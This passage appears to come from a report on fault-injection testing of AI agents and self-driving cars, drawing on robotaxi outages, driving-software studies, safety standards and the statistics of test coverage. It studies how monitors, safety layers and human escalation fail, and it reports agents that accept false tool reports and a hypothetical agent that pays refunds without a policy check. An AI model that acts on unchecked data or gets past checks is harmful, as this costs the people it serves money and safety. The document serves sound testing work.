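On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" but were still investigating, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The commonly cited figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet. Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars.

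The cause remains unclear. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had fixed. The best available clues come from *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). After about half an hour, a passenger stuck on an elevated ring road heard an automated message citing a "network issue". Because so many cars stopped together, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought they had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers. A bad software update or a mistaken command could also stop a whole fleet.

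The passenger's repeated calls to customer service went unanswered, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Its doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

In April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new permits for self-driving cars. The Straits Times carried the story as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which said companies could not add robotaxis, start test projects or enter new cities. Three government agencies had also told cities to review their own programmes. Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after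 long freeze* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported that permits were gradually returning after an industry-wide review. By August, passengers could again book Apollo Go cars in some outlying parts of Wuhan.

### When stopping is the dangerous response

Many of the stalled cars in both cities would have passed a test that checked only whether they stopped when they could not continue. But a car stopped at an intersection or on an elevated road is itself dangerous, unlike a held refund.

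The danger also grows with the number of stopped cars. Drivers can steer around one stopped robotaxi, but a San Francisco resident told Fortune that five had crowded the intersection outside his home. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the cars were blocking each other. Staff may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if their software treats each car as a separate case.

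A self-driving car that can't finish its trip should reach a safe state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith, a law professor, wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. Under the standard, Level 4 cars must reach safety without human help, while Level 3 cars can rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that waits for remote help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs in Level 3.

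A tester should therefore choose where the fault occurs as well as when. On a closed track, the tester could cut a car's link to remote staff when the car is halfway across an intersection, on a bridge, or beside a clear shoulder. The car should be able to stop without blocking the road, using only its own equipment.

Office software can also cause harm by stopping partway through a task. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's old insurance policy and then waits for a human to approve the new one. If the queue is long, the customer is uninsured in the meantime. The agent should get the approval before cancelling the old policy.

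### How quickly a queue gets out of hand

Suppose a large retailer has 20 reviewers for held refunds, and each clears one case a minute. Together they can clear 1,200 cases an hour, and they normally receive 500. If the policy store fails and 2,000 cases an hour arrive, the backlog grows by 800 cases an hour. These numbers are invented, but any queue grows when work arrives faster than reviewers can clear it.

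Let *λ* be the number of cases that arrive each hour, *μ* the number that the reviewers clear, and *t* the hours since the outage began. If the queue starts empty and reviewers take the oldest case first, then:

cases waiting = (*λ* − *μ*)*t* = 800*t*

wait for a new case = (*λ* − *μ*)*t* / *μ* = ⅔*t*

| Time since the outage began | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 133 | 7 minutes |
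| 30 minutes | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 800 | 40 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1,600 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 4 hours 30 minutes | 3,600 | 3 hours |

The queue lasts longer than the fault. If the store recovers after half an hour and arrivals fall back to 500 an hour, the reviewers reduce the backlog by 700 an hour and need another 34 minutes to clear it. There was a similar lag in San Francisco, where the city received most of its reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service but while many cars were still on congested roads.

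Daily averages don't show how long customers wait. With a two-hour outage, the retailer receives 15,000 cases in 24 hours, and reviewers working around the clock could clear 28,800. The cases use only 52 percent of the reviewers' daily capacity, yet some customers wait 80 minutes.

To stop the queue from growing, the retailer needs 34 reviewers or 40 percent fewer cases. It can also have reviewers take urgent cases first. Smith suspected that poor sorting of requests may have made the delays in San Francisco worse, and Waymo told the March hearing that it had set up a form of triage. If 200 of the retailer's 2,000 hourly cases are urgent, those cases hardly wait. After half an hour, a new ordinary case waits only slightly longer, 24 minutes instead of 20.

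### Breaking the human channel on purpose

The conditions for a real escalation still apply to each case, but the tester now needs enough cases to strain the people who receive them.

| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault | Kill the policy store and send 2,000 refund requests an hour | Every payment stays on hold, and a manager gets an alert within five minutes |
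| Missing reviewers | Log out 12 of the 20 without warning | Other reviewers receive their open cases, and customers see a realistic waiting time |
| Lost network | Cut the link between the pipeline and the queue | The pipeline notices that no receipt came back, keeps the payment on hold and tries a second route |
| Expired requests | Load 3,600 cases and move the staging clock forward | Old cases close unpaid, and a late approval releases no money |
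| Hasty approvals | Plant bad requests among the ordinary ones | Reviewers catch as large a share as on a quiet day |

The shared-fault test must run long enough for the queue to build up. After ten minutes, a new case waits only seven minutes, which would look acceptable. To save time, the tester can load a backlog at the start, and can use simulated reviewers before involving real ones. The alert should respond to arrivals, because five minutes into the outage only 67 cases are waiting and a manager still has time to act. At Waymo, 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. The same delay at the retailer would leave 733 cases in the queue, and the next case would wait 37 minutes.

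Removing 12 reviewers leaves eight, who clear 480 cases an hour and so fall behind even on an ordinary day. The tester should also combine this fault with the surge, since one event can cause both. For example, Waymo's own facilities lost power during the blackout. If an outage removes half the retailer's reviewers while 2,000 cases an hour arrive, 700 cases are waiting after 30 minutes, and a new case will wait 70 minutes.

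An overloaded escalation channel and a broken one can look the same to a passenger, but extra reviewers would help only with overload. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), several experts suspected that robotaxis in San Francisco had lost their mobile connection, while Waymo later attributed the problem to the number of requests. The pipeline can distinguish the two if the queue returns a receipt for every case. A receipt without a decision suggests overload, and no receipt suggests a broken link.

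The second escalation route needs its own network and staff, or it will fail along with the first, as Waymo's hotline did. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

The shop's three-hour limit on undecided cases creates a different problem in a long outage. Once the surge has lasted seven and a half hours, reviewers who take the oldest case first always open cases that are about to expire. Every customer then waits about three hours, and 800 of each 2,000 cases expire without a decision. The shop would do better to turn new cases away once the expected wait passes three hours and immediately tell those customers to try again later. A car can't just let a request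 expire while it sits in the middle of an intersection, so when its time limit runs out, it has to move somewhere safer.

Hasty approval is the hardest fault to see because it keeps waiting times short. The 20 reviewers could keep up with 2,000 cases an hour by spending 36 seconds on each instead of 60, and a tester who measured only waiting times would count the run as a success. But in the earlier cost example, escalation was no longer cheaper than blocking once reviewers caught 85 percent of bad requests instead of 90 percent.

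The tester can measure this share by planting requests that reviewers should refuse, first at 500 cases an hour and then at 2,000. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 70 percent at the 5 percent significance level, the tester needs about 60 planted requests at each rate. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent takes about 680 at each rate. Planted requests should be rare, since reviewers who see one every few minutes will probably look harder than they would in a real outage. If one case in 50 is planted, even the smaller test needs 3,000 cases at each rate.

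Some of these tests need people from outside the company. Koopman proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. San Francisco has asked state regulators to require companies to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an emergency, and exercises on real roads where a city requests them. It wants these requirements to grow with fleet size. A drill with ten cars could easily have missed the December 2025 fault, because so few cars would not have sent enough requests to keep the remote staff busy.

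## How do these tests separate a dependable system from one that works only in normal conditions?

Suppose two refund pipelines have each passed 1,000 tests with every part working. Both pay the $400 refunds, refer the $4,000 ones to a supervisor and refuse second claims. If the policy store fails, one blocks the payment and the other pays. A shop has bought one of these pipelines, doesn't know which, and considers both equally likely.

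### What one kill test adds

Bayes' rule gives the odds that the shop owns the blocking pipeline once it has seen a test result:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result from the blocking pipeline ÷ chance of it from the paying pipeline)

When every part works, a dependable pipeline and one that works only in normal conditions are both certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a shop starts with even odds on which one it has, a thousand passes leave those odds unchanged.

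Now the shop kills the policy store during a refund. Suppose the blocking pipeline always passes this test and the paying one fails it nine times in ten, passing only when it has read the rules before the kill. A pass is then ten times as likely from the blocking pipeline (1 / 0.1). If the pipeline passes, the odds that it is the blocking one rise from even to 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent.

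The result depends heavily on how likely the test is to expose the bad pipeline.

| Chance that the paying pipeline fails the test | Probability of owning the blocking pipeline after one pass |
|---|---|
| 0% (every part working) | 50% |
| 1.25% (a randomly timed kill that must hit a 5-millisecond gap) | 50.3% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

A poorly targeted kill test therefore provides little more evidence than another ordinary test. How much a pass proves also depends on the starting odds. If the shop believes that only one pipeline in five blocks, passing a test that catches 90 percent of non-blocking pipelines raises the probability that this one blocks from 20 to 71 percent. A failure shows that the pipeline does not block, provided the test equipment worked, because a blocking pipeline always passes.

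The shop still needs its ordinary tests as control runs, to rule out a pipeline that refuses every refund.

### How often failure-handling code is to blame

The example matters only if real systems resemble the paying pipeline. The best-known evidence is old and comes from data-storage software. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 failures, randomly sampled from serious bug reports on five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access.

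Netflix's engineers cite this study's finding that 92 percent of catastrophic failures were caused by mishandling a survivable error. Among the less serious failures, only 25 percent involved such a mistake.

| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The programmer had left the code unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
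| Another mistake that running the code once would have revealed | 23% |
| A mistake that is harder to find | 34% |
| Something other than error handling | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58 percent, the share that Yuan and colleagues think simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught. One of the unfinished handlers brought down a production cluster of 4,000 machines. A programmer could easily make the most common mistake in a refund pipeline too, by writing code that logs "policy store unavailable" and then continues to the payment.

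The 92 percent figure shows where catastrophes came from in the programs studied. It doesn't show that most error-handling code is bad, because errors that the software handled correctly left no bug report for Yuan and colleagues to examine. The programs were designed to survive the loss of a machine, and none contained an AI model.

Developers had already tested these programs with random error injection and missed the 198 failures. Instead of more random faults, Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that makes it run, much as a tester places a kill point.

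The figures also suggest what such a test should include. Of all 198 failures, 77 percent required more than one event, and 58 percent happened only if a service started up. A tester who shuts down the policy store only while the refund pipeline is running could miss a flaw that appears when the pipeline starts with the store already down. Most of these tests would need little hardware, since 98 percent of the failures required no more than three machines.

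### Breaking self-driving software

Researchers have been injecting faults into self-driving software for longer than they have into AI agents. Cars also often have a separate safety function, such as emergency braking, so the experiments can show whether it takes over when the driving software fails.

An early example is DriveFI, a tool that Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) describe in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used it on driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. DriveFI measures a car's safety margin as

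*δ* = *d*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ − *d*ₛₜₒₚ

where *d*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*ₛₜₒₚ is the distance it needs to stop. The tool looks for faults that would turn a positive margin into a zero or negative one. In one example, another car changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer brake in time.

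Simulating all 98,400 candidate faults would have taken 615 days. The researchers used a statistical model of the car to select 561 of them in less than four hours, and 460 of these caused a hazard when injected. Several weeks of random testing, with 5,000 injections, caused no hazards. The software recalculated its commands many times a second and smoothed them, so most errors disappeared before they could affect the car.

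However, the computer crashed or hung in 7.35 percent of the random injections. Jha and colleagues expected the backup systems in modern cars to handle these failures, but did not test them. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the part making the decisions stops, which is the main question for a decision pipeline.

Some recent work measures how much damage a fault does without separating safe responses from dangerous ones. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, ran driving software on real onboard computers connected to a simulated road and dropped some of the camera images. The car completed 97.08 percent of its overtaking manoeuvres with 1 percent of images missing and 54.58 percent with 10 percent missing. Its completion rate for following another vehicle fell only from 99.58 to 94.16 percent. In these rates, a car that gave up overtaking and stayed safely in its lane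 counts the same as one that crashed.

Counting only collisions can also miss some effects of a fault. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, roughly half of them with false information about the surroundings. Five of the six types of false information raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, which gradually shifted the positions of other vehicles in a straight line, had no clear effect on collisions but significantly reduced the smallest distance between cars.

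The realism of the fault also matters. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), an overexposed camera led to an average of 28.1 safety violations by Baidu's Apollo software, compared with 9.6 for a general increase in brightness taken from a standard benchmark.

### Did the safety functions take over?

The clearest answer comes from *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025). The experimenters used OpenPilot, a program that steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. In simulation, they made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was, distorted the steering, or both. Without any safety function, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents each safety function prevented.

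| Safety function | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Emergency braking that used the false distance | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

When the distance reading was false, emergency braking worked every time if it had its own sensor, but only about one time in five if it used the same faulty reading. A test that only switched off OpenPilot's distance estimate could miss this weakness, since the braking function might detect a missing value but act on a wrong one. The refund pipeline has the same weakness if its policy check relies on the agent's summary of the order.

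Adding safety functions could also make things worse. With both faults, the simulated driver alone prevented more accidents than the driver and the automatic functions together. Emergency braking had priority and overrode the driver, although many of these accidents called for steering. Testing each function separately would not have revealed the conflict.

The driver in these runs braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or visible danger. The driver prevented 77.5 percent of accidents from false steering when the experimenters shortened this delay to 1 second, and 40 percent when they lengthened it to 3.5 seconds. This supports the earlier point that escalation loses value within seconds when a machine is moving.

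Other safety layers prevent crashes but stop too often. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) added a safety layer to a driving model, using a simpler obstacle detector whose limits engineers can verify mathematically. They made the model miss a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The model crashed in all ten runs on its own but never crashed with the safety layer. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane and posed no danger, the car finished every run without the safety layer but only one in ten with it, because the layer kept braking.

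An improved layer, which used the driving model's lane detection to judge whether an obstacle was in the car's path, finished seven of those ten runs. Engineers usually keep unverified model output away from a safety layer, and Bansal and colleagues prove that using it is acceptable only if the function that produces it is independent of the one the layer is checking. Their proof assumes that only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, the improved layer gives less protection than the plain one.

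Let *a* be the chance that faulty lane detection causes an accident by itself, *b* the chance that a missed obstacle does so when nothing catches it, and *c* the chance that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. When both functions fail, the chance of an accident is:

- *a* with the plain layer
- *a* + *bc* − *abc* with the improved layer
- *a* + *b* − *ab* with no safety layer

With invented values of 0.2 for *a*, 0.9 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, these come to 20, 56 and 92 percent. Finishing more journeys thus brings a larger risk when two things go wrong together. Bansal and colleagues assume that all sensors work, but a single broken camera could affect both lane and obstacle detection, so a tester should inject that shared fault first.

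A safety function can also take over on time and still fail to prevent the harm. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faulty instructions that told a simulated car to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste its fuel. The car could follow these instructions without hitting anything.

| Protection | Faults detected | Missions completed |
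|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Established method for preventing unsafe driving | 0% | 44% |
| Monitor that checks the current state of the mission | 41% | 44% |
| Monitor that predicts several steps ahead | 59% | 73% |

The monitor in the third row detected many faults, but often too late, so it saved no extra missions. The predictive monitor did better, yet 30 of its 108 runs failed, all after the car had switched to its fallback of slowing down and keeping to its lane. A test that recorded only whether the fallback had started would have passed all 30. For the same reason, the refund test checks that the case is in the supervisor's queue instead of accepting a log entry that reads "escalated".

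All these driving results come from simulated roads, and several come from only a few fixed scenarios. They are better evidence of how protections fail than of how often real cars would crash.

### Reliability and safety

Bansal's plain safety layer prevented every crash but finished only one journey in ten, so it was safe but unreliable. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a presentation by the engineer Yury Niño, defines reliability as meeting the system's requirements over time under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of losses, which can include injuries, lost money or lost private data.

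A refund pipeline that pays every customer within a second, even when the policy store is down, is reliable by most measures but unsafe. Ordinary chaos tests could make it look good, since engineers usually run them to check whether a service stays available.

Niño's argument is that breaking components at random does not reveal which breakages lead to losses. Dangerous failures often come from the interaction between parts that each work as designed. Niño therefore proposes choosing the faults through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards by studying how the parts of a system control one another. The combined approach, called Fragere, has four steps:

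1. **Name the losses and hazards.** For the shop, a loss is money it never meant to pay. The hazard is a payment that leaves without a valid check.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The policy check controls the payment service. It depends on feedback such as the current rules and the list of past refunds.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions and turn each into a hypothesis.** One unsafe action is "pay" without a verdict. The hypothesis is that this never happens while the policy store is down.
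4. **Run the experiment** in a copy of the system that serves no customers.

The third step is the most useful for choosing which faults to inject. In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four ways, and each suggests a different fault for the refund pipeline.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example | Fault to inject |
|---|---|---|
| The system omits it | No supervisor receives the held case | Cut the link to the queue |
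| The system takes it when it shouldn't | The pipeline pays without a verdict | Kill the policy store before the pipeline reads the rules |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The pipeline pays on an expired verdict | Delay the payment request by two minutes |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The hold ends before a supervisor decides | Restart the pipeline while the case is waiting |

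Testers can also use the analysis to decide which faults to test later. Stopping the service that displays product photographs might annoy customers, but it can't lead to an unapproved payment.

### How well does the analysis choose?

Niño applies the method to a bank's conversational agent, and one example shows how easily a tester can slip back into measuring reliability. The hazard is that the connection to the bank's systems slows, the software between the agent and those systems times out, and the agent still tries to complete a transaction. The matching experiment delays calls to the bank by five seconds under heavy load. It passes if everything keeps working, and fails if the user sees a timeout and the bank does not process the transaction.

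That failing result may be a safe block. If the bank has not moved the money and the user knows that the request timed out, nobody has lost anything. The dangerous result is the lost reply described earlier, in which the transaction goes through despite the timeout message. A test based on the stated hazard would check the bank's records for that transaction and would not count the timeout alone as a failure.

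Another of Niño's examples matches its hazard more closely. A user says, "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop", and the agent fails the test if it makes the purchase. Nothing breaks in this test, which illustrates that some losses can occur without a fault. The presentation reports no measurements, so it can't show whether Fragere finds more dangerous faults than an experienced engineer would.

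In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used STPA more narrowly, to decide when to inject a fault. They flipped two bits in the neural network that OpenPilot uses to read the road, as radiation can do to a computer's memory. Under one STPA rule, an unwanted acceleration is most dangerous when the car is less than about 2.5 seconds behind a slower vehicle.

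Using STPA, a hazard analysis method, to choose when to inject faults caused slightly more forward collisions, but the choice of bits mattered far more. Random bits never caused a forward collision, whatever the timing. Bits selected for their effect on the car's path caused one in 21.5 percent of runs at random times and 24.5 percent at times chosen with STPA. The same change in timing had a larger effect on how often the car followed too closely, which rose from 31 to 42.25 percent of runs. The comparison probably understates the value of timing, because Zhao and colleagues limited their random times to a stretch when the car was already moving fast and close to the one ahead. The results suggest combining hazard analysis with technical knowledge of the weakest components.

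### What standards and laws ask for

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, includes fault injection as a test method. Engineers use it during development to analyse safety properties and verify safety mechanisms (Abboush, *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, 2025). They can inject faults into simulated models early on, and into physical hardware once a prototype exists (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics from which ISO 26262 derives, includes a similar technique, fault insertion testing.

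Both standards are closer to the refund test than most AI guidance is, because they call for the manufacturer to define a safe state for each hazard and show that the system reaches it. The manufacturer chooses that state based on its analysis. For a car it might be a full stop, though the robotaxis stranded in San Francisco show that stopping isn't always safe. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. If every component works as designed but the model misjudges the scene, a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies instead. Neither ISO 26262 nor IEC 61508 specifies how long an AI agent may wait for a supervisor or what it should do if none replies.

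Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to do this, but doesn't require fault injection or specify when a system should block, escalate or carry on. A separate article on human oversight requires that people be able to intervene and stop the system, but doesn't cover a pipeline that is waiting for a supervisor who never answers.

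These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. Those standards could specify the fault tests that Article 15 leaves out.

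The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it should demonstrate that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and decide who is responsible for overriding it or switching it off. The framework doesn't define a safe failure for any particular action. During an outage, one shop could define "safe" as blocking every refund and another as paying small ones, and both could say they follow the framework.

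AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* gives the most specific advice on how often to test agents. It recommends injecting faults at least once a month, outside the live system, and stopping the release of any new version that fails. It also recommends that the operations team practise responding to deliberate failures every three months, which tests the team's alerts and written procedures as well as the software. Monthly tests make sense because a pipeline that once blocked correctly may behave differently after an update to the model or its framework.

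For each fault, AWS tells developers to write down which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery should take. These criteria don't cover blocking an action or handing it to a human. Suppose the shop's fallback is to skip the policy check. When the store fails, the fallback starts at once, customers notice no loss of function, and the pipeline returns to normal within a minute of the store's recovery. The pipeline meets all three criteria but pays unchecked refunds. To catch this, the shop would have to add the earlier conditions for blocking and escalation to its criteria.

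## How much does a passed series of tests prove?

Suppose the shop adds those conditions, kills the policy store during 300 test refunds and finds no unchecked payments. A pipeline that wrongly pays one refund in 200 while the store is down would still pass all 300 tests 22 percent of the time.

The shop wants to know the pipeline's coverage, the probability that it responds safely when a stated kind of fault occurs. Engineers first used the idea for computers that switched to a spare part when one broke. Bavuso's *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems* (1979) traces it to 1967. Bobbio's *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems* (1990) describes early work at IBM that defined coverage as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage.

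The IBM researchers found that coverage strongly affects reliability. Suppose a computer and its spare each have a 1 percent chance of breaking during a mission. The system fails about once in 10,000 missions if the switch to the spare always works, and about six times if the switch works 95 percent of the time. Adding spares may not help. In one flight computer that Bavuso modelled, two extra memory modules raised the predicted chance of failure because more parts meant more faults, and the model treated a second fault during recovery as fatal.

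### The limit after a clean series

Let *p* be the probability of an unsafe response to the fault, which is 1 minus the coverage. The chance of *n* independent runs without an unsafe response is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Doctors use the same rule to estimate the risk of complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had more than 30 patients and no disasters.

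| Clean runs | Upper limit on the unsafe rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5 percent of such series would have no failures. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit.

A single unsafe payment in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. The shop can't restore the old figure by repairing the flaw and deleting that run, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

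### From a rate to a number of payments

A coverage estimate applies only once a fault has occurred, so Arlat and colleagues combine it with how often faults happen. Suppose the policy store fails 12 times a year and each outage affects 1,000 refund decisions. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit is:

12 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 120 unsafe decisions a year

This figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using upper limits out of caution may backfire when they feed into further decisions. For example, a shop that expected 120 unsafe payments a year because that was the upper limit might replace this pipeline with an older one known to make 60, and end up worse off if this pipeline would have made fewer.

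A forecast needs an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely, the expected rate after *n* clean runs is 1/(*n* + 2), which gives about 40 unsafe decisions a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives about 20. Evidence such as how often similar pipelines have failed is a better starting point than either.

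To bring the ceiling below one unsafe decision a year, the shop needs about 36,000 clean runs. At one minute per run, that takes 25 days on one staging copy. This is feasible, but only if the runs are independent.

The annual figure also doesn't show how the mistakes would be spread out. An average of 120 could mean ten unsafe payments in every outage. It could also mean 1,000 in one outage about every eight years, if a flaw affects either every refund in an outage or none of them.

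### When 300 runs are worth fewer

The calculation requires independent runs, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. In many test series, the runs are not independent. Suppose the tester makes up 15 refund cases and runs each one 20 times. If each case always ends the same way, the shop has 15 independent results instead of 300, and the upper limit is 18 percent.

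Agents don't always behave identically on repeated runs, so the repeats may have some value. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same case, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 29 independent runs, and the upper limit is about 10 percent. Testing new cases therefore provides more information than repeating old ones.

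SSCBench, a test by He and colleagues, examines how agents handle false information from tools. The researchers repeated some cases up to three times with the same model. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the runs differed in whether or when the agent saw evidence against the false information. Running each case only once would have missed this variation.

Runs in which the fault had no effect shouldn't count. Arlat and colleagues call a run "non-significant" if the injected fault never produced an error. He and colleagues lost only 2 of their 1,191 runs this way, but far more are lost when faults are timed randomly. Of 300 randomly timed kills, about four would hit the 5-millisecond gap between "allow" and payment. If those four runs were clean, the upper limit on the failure rate at that kill point would still be 53 percent, even if the other 296 runs were also clean.

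The length of each run also affects the result. Arlat and colleagues count a safe response only if they see it before the observation period ends, so a slow response makes their coverage estimate too low. But a tester who stops watching too early can also miss an unsafe payment and count the run as safe.

### When the model or the faults change

A passed series of tests is evidence only about the system that the tester ran. He et al. compared five models on airline reservation tasks in which a tool reported a successful change but had changed nothing. DeepSeek-v4-pro relied on the false report in all 30 runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in all 25, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 1 of 29. The five-model average of 72 percent would be a poor guide to any of these three. An organization that replaces its model therefore needs to run a new series.

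Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, explain why this applies to protective software as well as to the model. They study checkers, programs that look for another program's errors. A checker has no coverage of its own, because the share of errors it catches depends on which errors it receives. They write the probability that an error gets through as:

*P* = Σ *Q*(*x*) *θ*(*x*) [1 − *C*(*x*)]

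For the refund pipeline, *Q*(*x*) is the share of requests of type *x*, *θ*(*x*) is the chance that the agent proposes a forbidden refund, and *C*(*x*) is the chance that the policy check catches it. The numbers below are invented.

| Type of order | Share of requests | Forbidden proposals | Caught by the check | Requests that lead to a forbidden payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | 50% | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |
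| Several items | 50% | 10% | 50% | 5% |

On average, about 2.5 percent of requests lead to a forbidden payment. A tester who multiplied the average error rate, 5.5 percent, by the average share of errors the check misses, 25.5 percent, would get only 1.4 percent. This estimate is too low because the agent makes most of its mistakes on the orders where the check is most likely to miss them.

Even a better model can make the pipeline less safe. Suppose the old model proposes 100 forbidden payments in 10,000 requests and the check catches 95. A new model proposes only 40 in the same number of requests, but they are harder to detect and the check catches 20. The number of forbidden payments that get through rises from 5 to 20.

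The same reasoning applies to the mix of faults. Suppose 270 of the shop's 300 runs shut down the policy store, 30 leave it running with outdated rules, and all are clean. For outdated rules alone, the upper limit is 9.5 percent. If all of next year's faults are of this kind, the upper limit is 1,140 unsafe decisions instead of 120. Even a mix based on user reports, such as MCP-Injector's, probably contains too few quiet faults.

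Popov and Strigini call it "generally invalid" to apply a coverage estimate to a setting with different faults or requests. In principle, the true value in the new setting could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, though they think the extremes unlikely. Their example of a sound estimate comes from testing a computer in a beam of radiation. Radiation that is stronger than in normal use but has the same mix of particles causes the same faults more often, so the estimate should carry over, unless new faults arrive before the computer has recovered from earlier ones. Programming mistakes can't be sped up like this, because injected mistakes may be quite unlike the real ones. Popov and Strigini still consider fault injection useful for finding flaws and for rejecting products that fail a minimum set of tests.

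### Did the agent ignore the evidence?

Even when testers count an agent's runs correctly, the results can mislead readers about why the agent failed. In SSCBench, He and colleagues injected four kinds of false information into simulated shopping and airline tasks. They recorded whether the agent relied on the false information, when it first used the affected fact, and when it first had enough evidence to tell the information was wrong.

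For the reservation changes that never happened, the main analysis covers 141 runs.

| When the agent saw evidence against the report | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the affected fact | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| All runs | 141 | 101 |

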